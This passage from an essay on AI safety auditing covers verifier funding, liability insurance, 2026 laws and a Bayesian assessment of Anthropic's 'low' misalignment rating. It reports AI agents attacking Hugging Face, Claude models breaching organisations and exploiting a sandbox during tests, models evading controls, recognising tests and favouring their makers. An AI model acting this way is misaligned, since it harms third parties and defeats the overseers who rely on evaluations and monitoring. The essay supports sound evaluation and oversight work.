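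Kalkar and colleagues would keep the licences but stop developers from choosing and paying their own verifiers. Companies would instead pay compulsory fees into a common fund, and an independent administrator would choose, assign and pay the verifiers. A separate body would decide who qualified for a licence. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests that neither the company nor the original evaluator could veto. The fees have precedents, since American drug companies already help pay for the FDA's review of their trial results.

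This is close to the Gujarat reform, though it wouldn't pay verifiers for accuracy. It is untested in AI, and it would give the fund's administrator a lot of power. A developer that could no longer choose its verifier might instead lobby over who ran the fund. Kalkar and colleagues would bar companies and verifiers from any role in governing the fund and have outsiders audit its accounts every year.

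### Liability insurance

AI Frontiers would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. Insurers lose their own money if they underprice a risk, so they should charge careless developers more. A credit rating agency, by contrast, risked mainly its reputation if it overrated a security. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers could hire the auditors.

The main weakness is that an insurer cares only about the losses it would have to pay for. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and its policy pays out at most $1 billion. The average damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer's average loss is only $1 million. An audit that halved the risk for a year would on average prevent $50 million in damage but save the insurer only $500,000. If the audit cost $1 million, the insurer would be better off not buying it.

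Insurers also base their prices on past claims, and there are hardly any for the disasters that worry people most. Some would rather not cover AI at all. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. If developers can choose their insurer, they may prefer one that asks fewer questions, although a very lenient insurer should eventually go broke.

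Insurance suits common harms that courts can trace to a product, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files. Insurers would soon have enough claims for such harms to know which developers were careless. A government would need to require audits for the risk of rare catastrophes, since insurers wouldn't buy those audits on their own.

### Laws and voluntary agreements

Kalkar and colleagues list American laws and bills as they stood in October 2026. The table adds the European rules and the White House accord:

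| Measure | What it requires | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, enacted July 2026 | A yearly audit of large frontier developers for catastrophic risks, from 2028 | Probably the developer | Probably the developer |
| California SB 813, listed as enacted September 2026 | State recognition for verifiers, but no duty to use one | Whoever wants an audit | Probably whoever wants it |
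| California AB 1405, enacted September 2026 | Registration of AI auditors by 2029 | Whoever wants an audit | Probably whoever wants it |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, introduced July 2026 | An assessment of large frontier developers every six months | The developer, from a list of licensed verifiers | The developer |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, voluntary | Independent external evaluation, if the developer can find a qualified evaluator | The developer | Probably the developer, unless the evaluator has other funding |
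| White House accord, signed September 2026, voluntary | An external auditor | The company | The company |

Illinois has the strongest American law because it makes audits compulsory. The auditors must be competent and "financially independent" of the developers, but Kalkar and colleagues list no public body that would assign or pay them. A developer may still be able to hire whichever qualified auditor it prefers, depending on how regulators interpret "financially independent".

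Accounts differ on whether SB 813 became law. AI Frontiers reports that the bill failed and describes a version that would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits. Kalkar and colleagues list it as enacted and mention no such protection, so they may be describing a later version.

The European code is voluntary, but a developer that signs and follows it is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Brundage and colleagues noted in January 2026 that many developers had signed, though Meta and the Chinese companies had not. The exception for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator could matter a lot while there are so few qualified evaluators.

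The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the White House accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Kalkar and colleagues see the accord as endorsing self-regulation, in which companies choose and pay their own evaluators.

None of these measures clearly provides for random assignment or a common fund. In how checkers are chosen and paid, they look more like Gujarat's audit system before its reform than after it. This isn't unusual, since in 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market where someone other than the audited company hired the auditor.

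### What outside checking costs

Giving auditors deep access creates a security risk. Anyone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, could run it without the developer's safeguards. Auditors can reduce the risk by working on the company's premises or on locked-down computers. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both the model and the evaluator's tests, but Brundage and colleagues say people have so far used it only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

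Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI for outside organisations, and many experts in the field own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit, but would let other team members do so if they disclosed it. Kalkar and colleagues worry that evaluators and company staff often move in the same social circles and think alike about AI's risks. Assigning evaluators at random wouldn't help much if they all overlooked the same risks.

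Audits also take time. A level 2 audit lasts months and may delay a useful product. Developers have sometimes given evaluators very little time, which makes a clean result less convincing. An audit can also go out of date within days if the developer changes the model or its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that certificates lapse when the conditions behind them change, with automatic monitoring to detect those changes.

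The hardest conflict of interest to remove is the evaluator's need for continued access. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their criticism because they need the developer's cooperation to test its next model. This can affect a charity that takes no money from developers just as much as a firm that does. A common fund wouldn't solve it unless the law also gave evaluators a right to the information they needed. Kalkar and colleagues propose letting companies object to a request for information and offer an alternative, with an arbitrator making a binding decision. Until something like that exists, readers can look at the contract terms, some of which OpenAI has published for its testers. They can also check whether an evaluator has published a finding that embarrassed a developer, and whether that developer let it test the next model.

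## Judging an AI developer's report on its own model

AI developers mostly judge the safety of their own models, whereas a drug company has to convince a regulator that has its patient records. AI developers choose the tests for a new model, run most of them, decide which results would be worrying and write the system card. California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that these laws let the companies decide what the framework says and check their own compliance. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks broken safety commitments. The group has a reason to emphasise failures, but she gives dates and scores that readers can look up.

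### The choices behind a test result

A developer saves several versions of a model during training and has to choose which one to test. Some developers also make a "helpful-only" version that answers any request, to find out what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. Anthropic states that the results in its card for Mythos 5.1 come from the final version unless it says otherwise.

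According to Gallagher, Google was less clear in February 2026. It updated a reasoning mode called Deep Think, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had done further tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had been running on a new model.

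Testers also decide how hard to try. A model that fails a dangerous task at first may manage it with better instructions, more time or extra training, so weak testing can make a dangerous model look safe. OpenAI made a serious effort with gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company trained the model towards dangerous uses to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve, and asked outside experts to review its methods. It then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

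The developer usually sets the threshold for concern as well, and even a precise threshold is little help if the company can decide afterwards which models it covers. In August 2025, xAI adopted an unusually clear one, promising not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released a model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, arguing that the threshold didn't apply because the model was designed for coding.

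Anthropic's handling of a result for Mythos 5.1 is harder to judge. A helpful-only version scored in the range the company associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test no longer distinguished well between strong models and used simulated people. Both are good reasons, but a reader should ask whether Anthropic would also have called a comfortably low score inconclusive.

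Under Anthropic's original safety policy, crossing certain thresholds would have forced a commercially disastrous slowdown. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, as saying that this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. Priya could likewise say that none of her four close calls in classifying side effects at the drug company was unreasonable.

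Many AI tests produce more text than people can read, so developers use AI models to grade it. The grader may come from the same company as the model it grades. Anthropic has even published Claude's review of the company's assessment of Claude.

Finally, the developer influences what the public sees. OpenAI's outside testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications, which it says is to protect confidential information and ensure accuracy. The contract excerpts it has released require written approval and classify the testers' results from unreleased models and the contract's terms as confidential. The payment terms are better, because OpenAI offers to pay all its testers, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on the result. Testers therefore have little reason to soften a finding to earn the fee, but a reader can't know whether an unfavourable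 finding is still waiting for approval.

### Indirect evidence of bias

Oostrom could measure the sponsorship effect because different funders had tested the same pairs of drugs. An equivalent study of AI would need many models that both a developer and an outsider had tested for the same danger, with similar access and effort. Researchers haven't assembled such a collection, so there is no equivalent of Cochrane's 1.27 for AI safety reports. Three publications from 2026 provide indirect evidence.

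The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents and survey answers up to 3 June 2026. Five companies answered the survey. Seven experts graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The top three all got a C+ for risk assessment.

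These grades describe how a company behaves and don't test whether any particular safety claim is true. They are still a reason to give Anthropic's reports a lower *b* than xAI's, where *b* is the probability that a company reports "safe" whatever the truth, but how much lower is a guess. The institute also has views of its own, and two of its 37 indicators give credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence, though these two could hardly explain the gap between first place and last. Each expert chose how to weight the evidence, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much they disagreed.

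In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether AI models go easy on the companies that made them. They gave 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies to 21 of those companies' models, using 25 different prompts, and scored how favourably each model discussed each story. The models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favourable about their own makers than about other companies, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (*p* < 0.00001). Finke and Casper found no such evidence for Alibaba, Meta or Google.

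The design is a little like Oostrom's, because it compares how different companies' models treat the same stories. On Finke and Casper's scale, 1 means that a model is entirely favourable to its maker and entirely unfavourable to everyone else, and 0 means no difference. xAI's models scored 0.15. In a response that Finke and Casper chose as an extreme example, Claude Opus 4.7 read about a customer who had waited more than a month for Anthropic to resolve a billing problem, and called it "a service quality issue, not a trust-breaking one". Finke and Casper can't tell whether companies trained this behaviour in deliberately, did so by accident, or had nothing to do with it.

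Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, studied a task closer to grading a safety test than discussing a news story is. He took 50 medical conversations, deleted the second half of the user's last message in each, and checked whether four AI models noticed that they lacked information or confidently answered anyway. Then he had models from the same four companies grade all 200 answers. Even after he adjusted for some graders being more lenient overall, graders tended to favour answers from their own company's model. For GPT-5.5 the advantage was about 10 percentage points, and leaving out each model's own grader changed which model looked most careful.

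The evidence for this favouritism is thin. Afrasyab tested it by comparing the real pairing of graders and models with every other possible pairing. Four graders and four models allow only 24 pairings, so the lowest *p*-value the test could normally give is 1/24, or about 0.04, which is what he got. He added this analysis in response to reviewers, after seeing the first results.

The graders' general leniency may matter more. On a sample of 50 answers, they credited 66% to 84% with appropriate caution, while two independent doctors credited 52% and 70%, so part of the gap depends on which doctor is right. Many of the deletions also cut a word in half, which may have made it obvious that something was missing.

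METR estimated that AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. Anthropic's threshold was a doubling of the pace, and the company stated that Mythos 5.2 had not reached it. Mowshowitz reports that METR's 95% interval ran from 1.62 to 2.28, and that the factor was 2 or more in 32 of METR's 100 refits of its model. METR's central estimate is consistent with Anthropic's statement, but its data leave much more doubt than Anthropic expressed.

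The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic stated in an update to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this statement on what it expected from future models, so it did not retract its judgment about Mythos 5.2. Still, someone who read only the system card would have missed the statement. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so a developer's legal filings are worth checking alongside its safety reports.

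### Disclosing incidents

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that somebody had attacked its systems a few days earlier. On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI published its full account on 26 August, the same day that the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published theirs. By these accounts, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack.

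OpenAI gets only limited credit for candour, because the victim had already made the attack public. The outside reports are more valuable. METR, for instance, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how OpenAI's test was scoring them, and it is useful to have an interpretation from somebody other than the developer. But the agents had been running on OpenAI's systems, so the investigators presumably depended on OpenAI's records. Agreement among the three accounts is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each were based on separate records.

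Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured cybersecurity tests, some as far back as April. One of the models was Mythos 5. Six days before the disclosure, in its card for Opus 5, Anthropic had described the alignment risk of Fable 5, the more heavily safeguarded form of Mythos 5, as very low.

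If Anthropic's risk assessors already knew on 24 July about the break-ins, they left out something important, perhaps because they were still investigating. If they didn't know, the company had failed to notice what its own models were doing, possibly for months. Readers of the July card couldn't have discovered the problem in either case. A doctor can check a registry for a company's unpublished trials, but the public has no register of AI evaluations that went wrong. Silence about incidents is therefore weak evidence that there weren't any.

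In August, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from very low to low, because the incidents had made it less certain. Its card for Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, repeated that rating and reported that an outside tester had seen the model exploit a sandbox weakness to read files it shouldn't have had access to. Anthropic rated that incident as low in severity. Its disclosure of the incident is more credible than its severity rating, because only the disclosure goes against the company's interest.

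### The "low" rating for Opus 5.5

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, it kept its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models at low. A low rating doesn't mean that the models always behave. Through monitoring, Anthropic had caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls, though in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it checked.

If a rating of "low" could mean one chance in a thousand or one in a million, hardly anything short of a catastrophe could show that it was wrong. The Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones.

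Anthropic gains most if people believe its safety claims. It was selling Opus 5.5 and preparing to list its shares, and many of its staff stood to gain from a successful listing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) presents the model's safety scores alongside the news that the model costs 40% less to run than Opus 5. Liability gives the company some reason to be careful, but not enough, because strangers would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe.

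The argument for the rating is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which makes eight main claims. Some of the premises are easier to check than others:

| Premise | What outsiders can check | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly | Tests on the released model | Tests on internal versions |
| Earlier Claude models showed no severe hidden misalignment | Public experience with those models | Anthropic's records of internal use |
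| The training was unlikely to produce such misalignment | Very little | Nearly everything about the training |
| Anthropic's alignment tests would probably have revealed it | Similar tests on the released model | How hard Anthropic looked, and how it graded the results |
| Safeguards inside Anthropic would probably prevent a catastrophe | Whether the described safeguards make sense | Whether they work as described |
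| Anthropic has considered the important ways things could go wrong | Whether it missed any, apart from redacted material | Nothing more, if the redactions are minor |

Outsiders can also check whether the premises support the conclusion. Anthropic calls severe hidden misalignment that would show up in all situations "very unlikely". It cites four lines of evidence and rates each as making such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Drawing the stronger conclusion from all four together is legitimate if they are independent. For illustration, if each line cut the odds of such misalignment by a factor of three, four independent lines would cut them by a factor of 81.

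But a model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could have misled Anthropic in several ways at once. It would have looked good in the alignment tests, and similar earlier models would have left a reassuring record. If the four lines of evidence amount to two independent ones, the odds fall by a factor of only nine. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Raising this objection doesn't require suspecting the company's motives.

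The rating also depends on applying an old argument to a new model. Anthropic's summary refers readers to the August report instead of making a new case for Opus 5.5. That report covers models other than Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2 in a separate section. Yet Opus 5.5 matches or beats the newer Mythos 5.1 on many tests, and Anthropic had already warned that Mythos 5.1 might be harder to monitor. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models the company had tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection.

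Mowshowitz finds this way of updating useful but worries about where it leads. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5.2's abilities weakened several parts of the argument, but said the conclusions had more support than they needed. That can be true of each new model until the argument no longer holds. A reader should ask Anthropic how much weaker the argument would have to become to change the rating.

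Readers have good reason to think Anthropic is competent, and some reason to think it is honest. It reported that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in one set of tests, which it ran without the safeguards that customers get. It also raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" in August, although by then the incidents were public and "very low" would have been hard to defend, and it could still release the model with a "low" rating.

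### What outsiders confirmed

METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before its release. The work was unpaid, which removes one reason for leniency. METR had 10 business days of access through the same kind of interface customers use, and ran five tasks. It wrote the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

METR examined whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR says it did not try to assess the model's alignment. Anthropic's statement in the system card that external testing agreed with its findings is also about AI research. But on the launch page, the sentence naming METR as an outside tester comes immediately before one about Anthropic's own alignment tests, so someone reading quickly could conclude that METR had confirmed the alignment results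 too.

A year earlier, when Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, it asked METR to review the whole argument and published METR's review with its own report. A similar review of the August 2026 argument, extended to Opus 5.5, would be far more relevant to the "low" rating than five tasks about AI research. Ideally, the reviewers would also see the training records and the logs of internal use, because outsiders can't check the premises that depend on them.

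### A range for *b*

All the probabilities here are illustrative. Suppose a reader starts with a 0.70 probability that the risk is low, as the doctor did with the pill. An honest assessor would report low risk 95% of the time if the risk is low, and might still do so 30% of the time if it isn't. The second figure is higher than the pill trial's 10% because hidden misalignment is hard to find and a model may recognise a test.

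A range of 0.2 to 0.5 seems reasonable for *b*. Anthropic's willingness to publish unflattering results supports the lower end. The higher end reflects how much of the assessment it controlled, how vague "low" is, and how much it would have lost if its rating had stopped the release.

| | Confidence that the risk is low |
|---|---|
| Before reading the report | 0.70 |
| After the report, if *b* = 0.5 | 0.78 |
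| After the report, if *b* = 0.2 | 0.84 |
| After the same report from someone with no stake | 0.88 |
| After a report from someone with no stake whose tests missed only 10% of risky models | 0.96 |

Anthropic's financial interest lowers confidence by between 4 and 10 percentage points, and the weakness of the tests lowers it by about 8. Replacing Anthropic with a disinterested tester who used the same methods would therefore restore roughly half of the lost confidence. A reader who thinks better of the tests, or began with more confidence, would get higher figures.

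It would be easy to count the same evidence twice here. If the reader set the 30% partly because AI graders are lenient, that leniency shouldn't also raise *b*. The system card and the *Risk Report* count as one report, because the card bases its rating on the *Risk Report*. METR's finding is about AI research, not alignment, so it shouldn't raise these figures.

### From belief to action

Somebody deciding whether to release a product needs to know how confident is confident enough. That depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a wrong release costs 20 times as much as a right one gains. If *p* is the probability that the product is safe, releasing it is worthwhile on average when:

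*p × 1 > (1 − p) × 20*

This holds when *p* is above 20/21, or about 0.952. With the pill's figures, in which tests miss 10% of unsafe products, one favourable report from a disinterested source raises the probability of safety from 0.70 to 0.957, just enough for release. The same report from a company with *b* at 0.3 raises it only to 0.859. The company's interest therefore changes the decision, even though safety is more likely than not after either report.

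If an independent tester then repeats the work and the product passes again, the probability rises from 0.859 to 0.983. That is comfortably enough, but it assumes that the two tests miss different things. A dangerous model that passes the developer's test may be just the kind that passes the outsider's test too. The table shows what happens if the tests share their blind spots:

| What the two tests miss | Probability of safety after both passes |
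|---|---|
| Each misses 10% of unsafe products, independently | 0.983 |
| Each misses 10%, and half of those are the same products | 0.970 |
| Both miss the same 10% | 0.955 |
| Both miss the same 15% | 0.934 |

In the third row, the outsider has corrected for the developer's bias but not for any weakness in the test, so the result is almost the same as for a single disinterested report. In the last row, the product shouldn't be released. With these figures, release isn't worthwhile if more than about 11% of unsafe products would pass both tests. Hiring a third and fourth tester who would miss the same problems wouldn't help.

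Different AI testers may share blind spots for several reasons. They may use the same public benchmarks or AI graders, and a model that recognises one tester's scenarios as tests will probably recognise another's. They may also rely on the developer for information. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.2 relied partly on what Anthropic told it about the model's results on internal research tasks. A second check is more useful if it uses a different method from the first, such as examining what the model did in ordinary use instead of inventing more test scenarios.

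For Opus 5.5, the illustrative range of 0.78 to 0.84 falls well short of 0.952. An independent review of the same quality, with no shared blind spots, would raise it only to 0.92 to 0.94. This doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong to release the model. A reader who started at 0.95 would end up above 0.96 even with *b* at 0.5, but most of that confidence would come from what they believed before reading the report.

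Twenty to one may also be far too low a ratio for a catastrophe. If a wrong release did 1,000 times as much harm as a right one did good, the developer would need a probability of safety above 0.999 to justify release, and the 0.983 reached after two independent passes would not be enough. Testing alone is unlikely to provide that much confidence. A developer could instead reduce the harm a wrong release would do, by releasing the model to a few users first, limiting what it can do without human approval, and staying able to withdraw it. Outsiders can check some of those precautions, such as who has access to the model, without relying on the developer's word about what the model would do.
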